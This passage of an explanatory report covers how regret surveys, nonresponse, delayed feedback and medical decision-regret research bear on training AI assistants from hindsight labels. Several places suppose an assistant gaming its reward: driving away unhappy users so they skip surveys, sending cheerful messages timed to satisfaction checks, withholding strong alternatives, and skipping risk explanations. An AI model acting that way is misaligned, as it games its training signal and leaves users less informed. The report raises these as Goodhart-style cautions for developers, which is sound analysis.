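$$\ln\frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 0.32.$$

The early labels would train the assistant to be cautious and the late ones would train it to be bold, even though the two users had made equally bad choices.

The evidence that early labels favour caution is stronger than the evidence that later ones favour boldness. If the developer used the museum visitors' answers, the early labels would still favour staying, by about 0.32, but the lifetime labels would favour neither option. None of these studies followed particular decisions for twenty years, and the result after one year is a guess. A large real difference between the options could also outweigh the effect of when the labels are collected. If most people who go abroad are delighted within a week, even the earliest labels will favour going.

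Early reports are also weak because the result is still provisional. Nine studies in *Investigating the conditional effects of action versus inaction decisions on regret* (2026) suggest that people who chose for a good reason feel less regret about a temporary setback than people who had no responsibility for the decision. Having a good reason reduces regret less once the bad result is final. An assistant that gave persuasive reasons for moving might therefore get good ratings in the first week even if the move was a mistake.

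When people are asked can matter for other choices too. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, which studied choices between work and pleasure, guilt about indulging faded with time, while the feeling of having missed out grew. The researchers found that the difference between action and inaction couldn't explain this pattern. A developer who waited years to ask people about advice on work and leisure might therefore train an assistant to recommend more holidays.

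It seems sensible to choose a date when the important facts will be known. After a year, the woman knows whether the work suits her and whether she has friends, which she couldn't know after a week. After twenty years she would know more about her career, but her fears would have faded and her memories changed. Long waits also lose respondents and delay training.

A developer could reduce the effect of when people are asked about regret by comparing people who made the same kind of choice, such as moving abroad. If those who took jobs in small towns regretted it more than those who moved to cities, the assistant could learn to warn people about small towns. But it couldn't learn from this comparison whether to recommend moving abroad at all.

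Labels that users volunteer are especially likely to favour caution. Most of the Claude users who wrote that they regretted sending a message had recently done something that turned out badly. Someone who decided not to send one has no angry reply to report, and if they regret their silence years later, they are unlikely to return to the same chat to say so.

### The comparison that people have to imagine

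When people regret a choice, they compare its result with that of an option they didn't take, which they rarely learn. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026) therefore model regret as depending on what a person believes afterwards about how another choice would have turned out. Two people with equally good jobs abroad could report very different amounts of regret because only one of them believes staying home would have brought a promotion.

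These beliefs are likely to be too favourable. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) describes work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede on people's tendency to overestimate their second choice. As with the overrated answers discussed under Goodhart's law, an option near the top of a long list probably ranks there partly because of an error in its favour.

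Suppose a woman compares many job offers, and each job's true advantage is, on average, half of what it appears to be. The job she takes looked 12 points better than average and the runner-up looked 10 points better, so their true advantages are about 6 and 5. After starting work, she learns that her job is only 6 points better than average. She never tries the other one, so she still thinks it is 10 points better. She regrets her decision, although she took the better job.

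People who stay where they are probably overestimate the option they rejected more than people who leave do. Someone who moves abroad knows a good deal about the job she left, while someone who stays has only an impression of the job she turned down. If the person who stayed feels regret twenty years later, some of it may come from comparing her actual life with an alternative she overestimates. That is a reason to be careful about treating late regret as wisdom, even when it is sincere.

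The wording of a survey can also affect the comparison. In the experiments reported in *What You See Is What You Regret*, drawing attention to some options increased regret, including among people who had acted, but the effect was weaker when more options were highlighted. People may therefore report more regret when asked "Do you wish you had taken the job in Lisbon?" than when asked how their current job is going. An assistant trained on the answers could also learn to avoid mentioning strong alternatives, which would reduce regret by leaving people less informed.

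Random assignment, as in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, could show whether encouraging people to go or to stay works out better on average, but not how any one person's life would have gone if they had made the other choice.

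## Who answers a late survey, and how can training use late or missing answers?

People who answer a late survey may differ from those who ignore it in the thing the survey measures, and the answers alone can't show by how much. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 users whether they regret advice they took from an assistant three months ago. In fact, 300 do. Many of those 300 have stopped using the assistant, so only 10% of them reply, compared with 30% of the other 700.

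| | Regret the advice | Don't regret it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Replied | 30 | 210 | 240 |
| Didn't reply | 270 | 490 | 760 |

Of the 240 replies, 30 (12.5%) report regret, although the true rate is 30%. A survey of a million users with the same reply rates would also give 12.5%.

A reply rate of 24% is realistic. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) found that the average survey got answers from only half of the people who had agreed to join the panel. POPROX, the news recommender for researchers, sends its unpaid volunteers a short weekly survey, but *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* reports "very low engagement" with it. Many of these readers only look at the headlines, so their clicks don't show whether they liked the newsletter either. Paid panels can do much better. Luettgau and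 colleagues kept about 95% of their paid participants for a few weeks.

### Three kinds of missing answer

Statisticians classify missing answers by what determines who replies.

| Kind | Example | Are the replies a fair sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | A faulty mail server loses three-quarters of the surveys | Yes, but a smaller one |
| Missing at random | New customers reply less often than regular ones, but within each group regret makes no difference to who replies | Only within each group |
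| Missing not at random | Customers who regret a purchase reply less often than otherwise similar customers who don't | No |

Answers are "missing at random" if the developer's records account for the differences between people who reply and people who don't. The name is misleading, because the two groups can still be very different.

In the regret survey, answers are missing not at random, but the developer could not tell this from the 240 replies. If only 12.5% of users regretted the advice and everyone had a 24% chance of replying, the developer would expect the same 30 regrets and 210 answers without regret.

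### What the silent users could change

If the developer assumes nothing about the 760 silent users, the true regret rate could be anywhere from 3% (30/1,000, if none of them regrets the advice) to 79% (790/1,000, if all of them do). This gap of 76 percentage points equals the share of people who didn't reply, so sending the survey to more people doesn't narrow it.

A limited assumption about who replies can narrow it. If users without regrets are $k$ times as likely to reply as users with them, the true regret rate is

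$$\frac{30k}{30k + 210}.$$

This gives 12.5% if $k$ is 1, 22% if it is 2, 30% if it is 3 and 42% if it is 5. A developer who is confident that $k$ lies between 1 and 5 can conclude that between 12.5% and 42% of users regret the advice. But $k$ could also be below 1, for example if angry users are the most likely to reply.

A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant may not need the true regret rate. If $k$ is the same for both, the version with less regret among its replies also causes less regret among all its users. But the comparison can mislead if a version changes who replies. Suppose a new version also leaves 30% of users with regrets, but exasperates them so much that only 5% of them answer the survey. The regret rate among its replies is 15/225, or 6.7%, so training would favour it. An assistant could therefore improve its late labels by driving away its unhappiest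 users, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

### Weighting the replies

Inverse-probability weighting can correct for answers that are missing at random. The developer estimates the chance $p_i$ that someone like person $i$ replies, and then calculates the average of the answers $H_i$ as

$$\hat{H} = \frac{\sum_i H_i / p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i},$$

adding up over the people who replied. Someone with a 10% chance of replying counts as ten people, because they stand in for nine similar people who stayed silent.

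Here is an example with made-up numbers, in which regret doesn't affect who replies within each group.

| Customers | Number | Regret rate | Reply rate | Replies | Regrets among replies | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 500 | 50% | 10% | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Regular | 500 | 10% | 40% | 200 | 20 | 2.5 |

Without weights, the regret rate is 45/250, or 18%. With weights, it is $(25 \times 10 + 20 \times 2.5)/1{,}000$, or 30%, the correct rate. A developer can use the same weights in training, so that a new customer's label counts four times as much as a regular customer's. (Meta also weights the replies to its video surveys.) Weighting adds noise, because the result depends heavily on 50 new customers. The 250 weighted replies are only about as informative as 160 equally weighted ones.

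Weighting works only if the records include what makes people reply. If regretful users in the original survey look like everyone else in the records, every reply gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 12.5%.

### Modelling the decision to answer

A Heckman selection model tries to correct for answers that are missing not at random. It has one equation for whether people reply and another for what they would say, and it allows the unmeasured influences on the two to be correlated. If contented people are more likely to reply for reasons the developer can't see, the model tries to estimate how much this raises the average. For a person with recorded characteristics $x$,

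$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid x, \text{replied}] = x\beta + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}.$$

Here $x\beta$ is the average answer such people would give if they all replied, $\rho$ is the correlation between the unmeasured influences, and $\sigma$ is how much those influences make answers vary. The score $z$ is higher for people who are more likely to reply, $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of $z$. The final fraction, called the inverse Mills ratio, is largest for the people who were least likely to reply.

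The model assumes that the unmeasured influences follow bell curves. It is much more reliable if the developer knows something that affects whether people reply but not what they would say, such as whether they were randomly chosen to get a reminder. Without this, the correction depends almost entirely on that assumption.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this correction in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, and about a year later 439 of them answered a second survey. Few of the others seem to have refused, because about 60% of the original group had left Prolific, the site that recruited them, and the researchers couldn't contact them. By these figures, about 92% of the people they could still reach answered.

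People who were one standard deviation happier than average at the start had about 27% lower odds of returning, and heavy users were also less likely to return. Comparing everyone's first answers with the second answers of those who returned would therefore show a fall in well-being even if nobody's well-being had changed. The bias in the regret survey runs the other way, because there the unhappy users stopped responding.

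The strongest predictor of returning was how many tasks a person had already completed on Prolific. The researchers used this number to model who returned but left it out of their equations for well-being, so it could help separate the causes of returning from the causes of well-being. That works only if the number of tasks isn't related to well-being in some other way. But someone who spends hours on paid surveys may spend less time with other people, which was one of the things the study measured. The study's main finding, that sustained use of AI companions went with lower well-being, therefore depends on assumptions about the missing 63%. The researchers acknowledge that their correction can't remove bias from unobserved causes.

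Of the 439 people who returned for the follow-up survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. A survey inside the app would have missed them, but the study recruited people outside the product.

### What reminders do to reviews

When people choose whether to respond, few responses tend to fall in the middle of the scale. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) examined over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, the majority of reviews were very positive, some were negative and few were in between.

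Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, suggest that people with middling experiences forget to write reviews or lose interest sooner. In their model, each day a customer writes a review with probability $r$. A customer who doesn't write one drops the idea with probability $\varphi$. The share who ever write a review is

$$\frac{r}{1 - (1-r)(1-\varphi)}.$$

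Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of writing a review each day. If people with extreme experiences have a 2% daily chance of dropping the idea and people with middling experiences have a 10% chance, 34% of the first group eventually write a review but only 9% of the second do.

The researchers tested this with a European travel site, which randomly varied when it asked customers to review a hotel after their stay. They counted ratings of 1, 2, 3 or 6 out of 6 as extreme. On the day after the trip, 55% of reviews from customers who had received the request were extreme, compared with 61% from customers who hadn't. The request seems to have prompted more people with middling experiences to leave reviews.

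*Extremity Bias in Online Reviews* (2021), the published version of the paper, concludes that people with extreme experiences are also more eager to write reviews. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2020) likewise reports that asking customers for reviews makes the reviews more representative. Reminders are therefore an easy improvement, but most answers are still missing. Customers on the travel site reviewed only 18.6% of bookings, even though most of them received requests.

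### Pursuing a few silent users

Instead of sending everyone more reminders, a developer can pick some of the silent users at random and make a serious effort to reach them, for example by phoning them and offering to pay. Suppose it picks 76 of the 760 and they all answer. On average, 27 of them will report regret. Each of them represents ten silent users, so the estimated regret rate is

$$\frac{30 + 10 \times 27}{1{,}000} = 30\%.$$

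The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 22% to 38%, but it is still far narrower than 3% to 79%. The method works without a theory of why people didn't reply. For training, the developer can give each of these 76 answers ten times the weight of an ordinary reply.

Getting nearly everyone to answer is hard. If 15 of the 76 don't answer, they represent 150 users, which adds back 15 percentage points of uncertainty. Organisers of the survey panel described above used to phone everyone who hadn't answered online, if they had a number. But people may give more polite answers to an interviewer than on a web form, so it would be worth phoning some of those who had already replied to see whether their answers changed.

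### When silence means "not yet"

Some labels are missing only because it is too early to observe them. Suppose 30% of customers will eventually return a product, after ten days on average. Three days after the sale, most of those returns haven't happened yet, so a developer who counts every unreturned product as a success will overrate the advice to buy it.

Advertisers have a similar problem, because people may buy a product up to a month after seeing an ad. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) deals with this by modelling the delay as well as the purchase. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, write out the probabilities, which work equally well for returns. Let $p$ be the chance that a customer ever returns the product, $f(d)$ the probability density of a delay of $d$ days, and $s(e)$ the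 chance that a return takes longer than $e$ days. The likelihood of each record is

$$\begin{cases} p\,f(d) & \text{if the customer returned it after } d \text{ days} \\ (1-p) + p\,s(e) & \text{if they still have it after } e \text{ days.} \end{cases}$$

The term $1-p$ covers customers who will keep the product, and $p\,s(e)$ covers those who will return it later. Training adjusts the estimated return rates and delays to make the whole set of records as probable as possible.

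If delays follow an exponential curve, as Chapelle assumed, the example gives these results.

| Days since the sale, with no return | Chance that the customer will still return it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 30 | 2% |

Yoshikawa and Imai object that real delays often have other shapes. For example, returns might bunch just before the refund deadline. Their method therefore learns the shape from the data.

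Other methods change how training uses recent records. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, reweight these records to make up for purchases that haven't happened yet. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes a simpler approach that counts each case as a failure straight away and adds a success if a purchase follows. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, estimate how each late label would have changed the model and adjust it without retraining from scratch.

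These methods suit returns better than regret, because a shop records every return, but a developer learns about regret only if the user reports it. If a share $p$ of users feel regret and a share $q$ of those users ever report it, the developer can estimate only $p \times q$ from the reports. For example, 3% of users will report regret if 30% feel it and a tenth of them report it, or if 10% feel it and three-tenths of them report it. The developer can't distinguish these cases by waiting longer, but can by phoning a random sample of silent users.

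### Predicting late answers from early ones

A developer may be able to use early signals to estimate what people will say later. One method is the surrogate index of Athey and colleagues, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) reviews. The developer uses records of past users to learn the average late outcome $Y$ for people with given early signals $S$ and background characteristics $X$:

$$\mu(S, X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X].$$

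The developer then randomly assigns new users to two versions of an assistant, calculates $\mu$ for each user from their early signals, and compares the two versions' averages.

Suppose 10% of past users who were happy after three days had regrets after three months, compared with 50% of those who were unhappy. A new version raises the share of users who are happy after three days from 60% to 80%. The predicted regret rate falls from $0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 26\%$ to $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 18\%$.

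*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) states two assumptions behind such a prediction. Surrogacy means that once we know people's early signals, also knowing which version they used doesn't help us predict late outcomes. Comparability means that early signals predict late outcomes in the same way for past and new users. Surrogacy fails if the new version makes people happier only by reassuring them, because the additional happy users still have a 50% chance of regret and the true regret rate stays at 26%.

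In business, early signals often predict later outcomes well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) estimated an effect on revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, cites a review of 200 experiments at Netflix. In that review, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

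Most participants also thought that effects rarely reverse over time, and that published work probably exaggerates how often they do because reversals are more interesting. The reversals at Facebook and YouTube may therefore be unusual. But participants considered reversals more likely for changes to the quality or relevance of content, the closest item on their list to quality of advice. For example, when Bing deliberately showed people worse results, they worked harder to refine their searches, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Bad advice from a chatbot could similarly prompt more follow-up questions at first.

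Spotify uses early signals to recommend new podcasts. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, wanted to find shows that people would keep listening to for 60 days, but new shows don't have 60 days of data yet. They trained a model on complete listening histories for older shows. The model uses each day's listening data for a new show to update its estimate of the show's 60-day result and how uncertain that estimate is. The system sometimes recommends shows it is unsure about to learn more about them. In an experiment on Spotify, this did better than a system that ignored the partial histories.

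How much an early signal helps depends on its correlation $\rho$ with the late outcome. If both follow bell curves, knowing the signal removes a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in the outcome. A correlation of 0.8 removes 64%, but 0.3 removes only 9%. A podcast's first week may predict its next seven well, because both are measures of listening. A user's mood in the first week after leaving a job may be much worse at predicting whether they will regret leaving in a year.

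### When training breaks the link

Goodhart's law applies to early signals too. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe called this "metric gaming". Suppose activity on day 7 has usually predicted activity on day 60. A team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7 without making anyone more likely to stay. Similarly, an assistant trained to raise satisfaction on day 3 could learn to send a cheerful message that day.

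The link may be misleading even before anyone exploits it. People with a lot of free time may use a service heavily both now and later, without the early use causing the later use. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, methods that relied on such patterns often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong. Averages can also hide differences between users. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could greatly increase activity among loyal subscribers and slightly reduce it among those close to cancelling, so that total activity would rise while more people left.

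Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. Companies have few such experiments and usually stop obviously bad versions early, so they have little data on the long-term effects of bad versions. An AI developer could keep a small random group of users on each major version and survey them months later. If initially satisfied users of the new version had more regrets than initially satisfied users of the old one, the developer would know that early satisfaction had become a less reliable signal.

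### Old labels and shared credit

By the time a label arrives, the developer may have replaced the model whose answer it rates. A reward model trained on old answers can still score new ones, and it should do reasonably well if the new model gives similar advice. But the new model may make mistakes that the old one never made, and the labels won't cover those until users have had time to regret them.

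Training the new model directly on old answers is harder. A standard correction weights each old answer by how likely the new model is to give it, divided by how likely the old model was. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each word, so small differences compound. If the new model gives each of 200 words a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the answer gets a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. One person's regret could then outweigh thousands of other labels. Developers can cap the weights, but this brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

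A late label may also cover many conversations, which makes it as hard to train on as a rating of a whole social media session. Suppose someone rates an assistant after 40 conversations over three months. If all 40 contribute equally and independently, each explains only 2.5% of the variation in ratings. Even with many users, giving every conversation its user's overall rating could unfairly penalize medical advice, because people who are ill ask more medical questions and may be unhappier three months later whatever the assistant told them.

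Random assignment can help with this. If the developer flips a coin before every conversation to decide whether the old or the new version answers, nearly everyone who has 40 conversations will have about 20 with each version, and the developer will learn little from their late ratings. Assigning each person to one version for the whole three months makes people differ much more in how often they used the new version. With 40 conversations each, the developer would need only about a fortieth as many people to estimate the overall effect equally well.

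The developer could randomly choose which topics the new version handles for each person, to find out where it was better. One person might get it for health questions but not for money questions. If people who got the new version for health questions had fewer regrets three months later, the developer could credit its health advice, even without knowing which conversation had helped.

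## What has medicine learned from measuring decision regret?

Most patients report little regret about their treatment, and helping them make better-informed choices doesn't measurably reduce that regret. Medical researchers have asked patients about regret for more than 20 years, often with the same short questionnaire. Their results give a developer some idea of what the labels would record even if most users answered a survey about regret.

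### Five statements and a score

*Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) tested a questionnaire on four groups of patients who had made different health decisions. Patients rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Researchers reverse the ratings for the second and fourth statements, subtract 1 from each rating, multiply by 25, and average the results. A score of 0 means no regret and 100 means the most possible.

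| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | 2 (agree) | 25 |
| I regret the choice that was made | 4 (disagree) | 100 − 75 = 25 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | 3 (neither) | 50 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | 2 (agree) | 100 − 25 = 75 |
| The decision was a wise one | 2 (agree) | 25 |
| **Score** | | 200/5 = 40 |

This patient says she doesn't regret the choice, yet she scores 40, largely because the choice harmed her. The scale therefore combines how patients feel about a decision, whether they think it was right and how it turned out. Bad luck can raise the score even if the patient has no outcome bias.

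Reversing two statements matters because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Someone who answers "agree" to all five gets 45, so a middling score may mean only that the patient wasn't paying attention. The scoring is also easy to get wrong. PhenX Toolkit's *Data Collection Worksheet* leaves out the reversal and the division by five, so a researcher who followed its instructions literally would give a patient with no regret a score of 200.

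Brehaut and colleagues checked whether the five answers rise and fall together, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. If the $k$ statements vary equally and have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another, then

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}.$$

Cronbach's alpha for the regret scale's five statements ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, which implies an average correlation between statements of about 0.46 to 0.70. Regret was higher among patients who were less satisfied with their decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60) and among those who had felt more torn or uninformed when making it (decisional conflict, 0.31 to 0.52). Regret correlated only weakly with quality of life (about −0.26), so the scale isn't just a measure of how well someone is doing.

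*Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* notes that the original validation of the Decision Regret Scale didn't test whether people give the same answers twice. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* and found a reliability of 0.71. Roughly 70% of the variation in scores therefore came from lasting differences between patients, and the rest from changes between occasions.

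The scale doesn't work equally well everywhere. In a recent study, *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, alpha was only 0.401, which means an average correlation of about 0.12 between statements. With five answers so weakly related, it is hard to say what their average measured. Part of the difficulty may be that regret has more than one component. *The Regret Elements Scale* (Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues, 2016) separates the painful feeling from the thought that another choice would have been better, and connects only the thought with useful preparation for the future.

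### Most scores are near zero

By 2016, researchers had used the scale in at least 59 studies of real health decisions, and the average score was 16.5. Regret was higher among patients with more decisional conflict, less satisfaction with the decision, worse physical health afterwards or more anxiety. Dissatisfaction hardly counts as a separate cause, though, because a dissatisfied patient is unlikely to call the decision wise.

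An average regret score doesn't show how many patients report no regret at all. *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost* surveyed 108 men at least two years after treatment for prostate cancer. 49% scored 0, meaning no regret, 39% scored between 1 and 25, and 12% scored higher. As training labels, these scores would do little to distinguish good advice from excellent advice, because both would usually get a 0.

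Some groups have higher scores, as the Canadian survey *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* found. Some low averages may also understate regret because certain patients are missing from the data. In *Regret concerning treatment decisions in patients with primary or secondary brain tumors*, the researchers suspect that regret was more common among patients who didn't return the questionnaire, and it may also have been more common among those who died early. *Radiotherapy for Ductal Carcinoma In Situ*, a study of women treated for a very early form of breast cancer, got back only 35.4% of its questionnaires.

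Nobody has established how high a score has to be before it matters. A score of 20 counts as high regret in *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy*, as mild regret in the radiotherapy study, and as low regret in *The burden of choice*, which adapts the scale to doctors' choice of specialty. Using five statements instead of a single question can also change the result. *Psychological distress does not predict decisional regret in patients undergoing spinal reconstruction* classed 59% of patients as regretful on the Decision Regret Scale, counting any score above 0, but 37% on a single question. A company that reported the share of users with regret could make it look large or small by its choice of question and cut-off.

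### Regret after treatment for prostate cancer

Prostate cancer that hasn't spread is a good test case for hindsight labels because the best treatment depends on what the patient cares about. Patients can choose surgery to remove the prostate, radiation, or active surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer and treating it only if it progresses. Differences in survival are small, but the options differ in how often they cause sexual, urinary and bowel problems, and men differ in how much they mind each of these.

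Wallis, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Treatment Modality, Functional Outcomes, and Baseline Characteristics With Treatment-Related Regret*, followed 2,072 American men from around the time of diagnosis. They used a different five-question scale, designed for prostate cancer, and counted a score of at least 40 out of 100 as regret. The last column compares the odds of regret with those of men under surveillance, after adjusting for factors such as age, other illnesses and the risk level of the cancer.

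| First treatment | Men | Regret after five years | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 1,136 | 16% | 2.40 (1.44 to 4.01) |
| Radiotherapy | 667 | 11% | 1.53 (0.88 to 2.66) |
| Active surveillance | 269 | 7% | 1 |

An assistant trained on the raw percentages would learn to recommend surveillance, even though these men were not randomly assigned to treatments. Of those under surveillance, 78% had low-risk cancers, compared with 43% of those who had surgery. Among high-risk patients, regret tended to be higher under surveillance than after treatment, but only seven of them chose surveillance, which is far too few to draw a conclusion. The 7% regret rate under surveillance also combines a rate of 3% among men who stayed on surveillance with 14.7% among those who later needed treatment.

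Side effects explain part of the difference in regret between treatments. When Wallis and colleagues adjusted the comparison for changes in the men's health and for how their results compared with their expectations, the odds ratio for surgery fell from 2.40 to 1.73, and its confidence interval just included 1. Men whose sexual function had declined more were more likely to regret their treatment, but changes in urinary and bowel function were not clearly associated with regret.

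Unmet expectations were the factor most strongly associated with regret. Of the 190 men who said their side effects were much worse than expected, 48% regretted their treatment, compared with 10% of the others. Of the 31 who said the treatment had worked much less well than expected, 71% regretted it.

Wallis and colleagues measured this regret five years after diagnosis, and only then asked men what they had expected from treatment. A man who is unhappy with his treatment may misremember having expected more from it. This weakens the evidence for the researchers' suggestion that preparing patients better might help. The evidence about involvement in the decision is better, because men described their involvement near the start. Those who had taken a larger part were less likely to have regrets five years later.

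Disappointment also doesn't always lead to much regret. *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy* surveyed 419 men in Germany and Austria a year after surgery. In the survey, 54% said their erections were worse than expected, but their average score on the Decision Regret Scale was only 9.

Regret rates in the American study were close to those among men treated nearly 30 years earlier. Wallis and colleagues suggest that either treatment results haven't improved, or they have but patients' expectations have risen too. Similarly, if users expect more from each new version of an AI assistant, regret could stay at 13% for years while the advice steadily improves. Randomly assigning users to versions would help with this problem too.

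Regret reported many years after a decision may depend heavily on how people feel when asked. *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors* covers 3,408 German men who had surgery an average of 16.5 years earlier. About 11% regretted it, and the odds of regret were 2.3 times as high among men with symptoms of depression. A single survey can't show whether depression made the old decision look worse or a bad result contributed to the depression.

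### Do better decisions reduce regret?

Observational studies suggest that patients are less likely to have regrets when their doctors discuss all the options. Wallis and colleagues cite one in which 12.1% of prostate cancer patients who had such a discussion had regrets, compared with 18.1% of the others. But good doctors may discuss more options and also get better results, and patients who are pleased with the result may remember the discussion more favorably.

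Experiments with decision aids avoid these problems. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains the benefits and harms of each option and helps people work out what matters most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 randomised trials for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

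| Measure | Trials | People given a decision aid, compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 107 | 11.9 points higher |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 25 | 1.94 times as likely |
| Informed choice that matched their values | 21 | 1.75 times as likely |
| Feeling uninformed | 58 | 10.0 points lower |
| Decision regret | 22 | 1.2 points lower (95% interval: 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) |

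Decision aids improved people's knowledge and probably brought their choices closer to their values, but hardly changed their regret. On the Decision Regret Scale, changing one answer by one step changes the score by 5 points, so a difference of 1.2 points is equivalent to about one patient in four changing one answer by one step. *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids* reports a similar result for breast reconstruction, where three trials found an average reduction of 1.55 points that could easily be due to chance.

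People seem to expect better decisions to bring less regret, perhaps so strongly that they misread the evidence. *Clinician Needs and Requirements for a Decision Aid Navigator* cites the Cochrane review as strong evidence that decision aids reduce regret, although the review found no difference.

One reason for the small effect is that most patients have little regret to begin with. Another is that a well-informed patient can still have a bad result, and knowing more about the other options may make it easier to imagine having chosen one of them. Even a real effect would probably be small. Suppose scores for decisional conflict have a standard deviation of 20 points and regret scores one of 15, with a correlation of 0.4 between them. If conflict caused the whole association, lowering it by 10 points would reduce regret by

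$$0.4 \times \frac{15}{20} \times 10 = 3 \text{ points}.$$

That is about the largest reduction compatible with the trials.

These results are a problem for training an assistant on regret alone. The assistant would earn almost no extra reward for explaining the risks or asking people what matters to them, and it would finish sooner if it skipped both, even though these steps help people make the choice they would want to make if informed.

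The trials don't show that regret is useless. The Cochrane review treats it as a possible unwanted effect, and it is reassuring that giving people more information didn't increase it. But Cochrane's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* notes that no trial measured "preference‐linked health outcomes", meaning whether people got the results they cared about, so we don't know whether patients whose choices matched their values were better off later by their own standards.

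### When patients change their standards

Patients often change the standard they judge by, so what they say at different times may not be directly comparable. Researchers call this response shift, and *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* describes three forms. Someone who has been through severe pain may no longer call moderate pain "bad" (recalibration). They may come to care more about family and less about work (reprioritisation), or change their idea of what a good life includes (reconceptualisation).

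The idea comes from education research in the 1970s. Suppose a student rates her writing at 7 out of 10 both before and after a course. She may have learned nothing, or she may have improved and also learned to judge writing more strictly.

Researchers use the "then-test" to try to tell these cases apart. They ask people to rate themselves today, then to rate their earlier selves again by the same standard. If the student now gives her old writing a 4, her improvement on the then-test is 3 points.

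*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* shows how confusing this can become with an imaginary patient called Bill, who sees his doctor six months after a prostate operation. Bill rates his health today at 5 out of 10. His file shows that he rated it at 3 before the operation, but he now thinks it was a 9 back then. His change can be split as follows:

$$\underbrace{5 - 3}_{\text{change in ratings}} = \underbrace{(5 - 9)}_{\text{then-test change}} + \underbrace{(9 - 3)}_{\text{revised view of the past}}.$$

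Bill is 2 points better by his original rating and 4 points worse by the then-test. If his memory were perfect, the 6-point difference would all be response shift. But he had forgotten how anxious he was before the operation, so some of the difference is memory error, and the ratings don't show how much.

This is the main criticism of the then-test. *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* reports that more than half of the cancer studies it reviewed used the method. It also cites research in which men treated for prostate cancer misremembered how well they had functioned before treatment. Other methods aren't clearly better. According to *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, a review of all of them concluded that none gives results we can accept at face value.

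Measuring regret only once doesn't avoid the problem of changing standards, because a patient's view of whether a decision was right also depends on their standard when asked. Wallis and colleagues mention research in which nearly half of the men who became impotent after surgery said their impotence was "not a problem". Some may never have minded much, while others may have lowered their standard as they adapted to the illness.

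Asking people what matters to them, as well as how they are doing, can reveal some of these changes. In *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)*, people who had lost their teeth named the five areas of life most important to them, rated each one and divided 100 points among them. They repeated the exercise three months later. If someone named different areas, the researchers took this as a sign that the person's idea of a good life had changed. An AI assistant could similarly ask someone what they want from a new job before they decide, and ask again at the follow-up.

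### What an AI developer could copy

The most useful lesson from medicine may be to test a questionnaire's wording and then keep it fixed. OHRI's *Decision Regret Scale*, the official page for the questionnaire of that name, lets anyone use it for free, provided they change the wording only to name the condition or decision. But *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* found studies that had reworded the statements for relatives without testing the new versions. An AI developer would also have to run its own tests, since a scale that works for patients may not work for people who asked a chatbot about a mortgage.

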